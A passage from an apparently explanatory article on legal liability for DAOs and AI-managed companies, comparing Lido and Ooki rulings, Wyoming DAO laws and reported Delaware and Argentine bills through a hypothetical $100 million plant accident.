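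A judge took a similar view of Lido DAO, whose software lets people earn rewards on their cryptocurrency, in November 2024. An investor who had lost money on its tokens sued. The judge let him proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, as possible general partners, because the investor had described their part in running the organisation. The judge dismissed a fourth firm from the case because the investor had given too little detail about its role. These early rulings decided only whether the claims could go ahead, not whether any member had to pay.

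The cases weaken the argument that victims of autonomous software have nobody to sue unless lawmakers create a new kind of company, because members of an organisation with no legal entity may owe whatever it can't pay. But the Ooki case also partly supports the sponsors. It is hard to collect from a defendant that never appears in court, whereas a registered company has an address and perhaps a bank account.

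Liability that depends on taking part can discourage oversight, as with the *Bestfoods* ruling. The regulator treated people who had voted with their Ooki tokens as members of the DAO. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented partly because she thought this would discourage people from helping to govern such organisations.

In 2021, Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs, including DAOs managed by an algorithm. A second law, in force since 2024, covers nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. Both laws protect members from the organisation's debts, and neither requires minimum capital. An Argentine official cited Wyoming as a precedent, according to elDiarioAR. Registration can leave someone harmed by a DAO worse off, because they may have a claim against one company with few assets instead of many partners who are each liable for the full amount.

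Reports of the Argentine bill also mention a promoter with unlimited liability. This may be part of the rules for DAOs, since the clause on automated companies that MDZ quotes refers only to the company's own assets. The published accounts don't make this clear.

### A $100 million accident under both bills

Suppose our chemical plant, with $20 million of assets and no other debts, causes $100 million of harm to its neighbours. The table shows who pays if we ignore legal costs and assume that the Delaware minimum is $5 million and that the company passed the capital test before the accident.

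| Situation | The company pays | Others pay | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, if limited liability prevails | $20 million | Nothing | $80 million |
| The same, after the company has paid its owner $15 million | $5 million | Nothing | $95 million |
| Delaware, if the duty to add capital covers the accident and the owner is rich | $20 million | $80 million from the owner | Nothing |
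| The same, if the owner has only $1 million elsewhere | $20 million | $1 million from the owner | $79 million |
| Argentina, under the reported clause | $20 million | Nothing | $80 million |
| Argentina, if a promoter with $10 million has unlimited liability | $20 million | $10 million from the promoter | $70 million |
| An unregistered DAO whose members are partners | $20 million | Up to $80 million from the members | Depends on their wealth and whether victims can find them |

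Victims might have a stronger claim under either bill if the owner had itself done something wrong. Argentina's civil code, for example, lets courts hold a company's controllers responsible if they used it to break the law or defeat other people's rights. But an owner who had only left an AI in charge of a dangerous plant could dispute that it had used the company in this way.

Only a rich owner with a duty to add capital would have enough at stake to buy the $1.5 million valve before the accident. The valve would save the owner in the fourth row, who has $21 million at risk, just $630,000 in expected losses, and it would save the Argentine promoter and company $900,000 together. Delaware could close most of this gap by stating that the duty covers accident claims and by requiring the owner to prove that it can pay them. Argentina could require insurance. Neither change would help a neighbour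 who discovers the harm after an AIC has dissolved and the three-year limit for bringing claims has passed.
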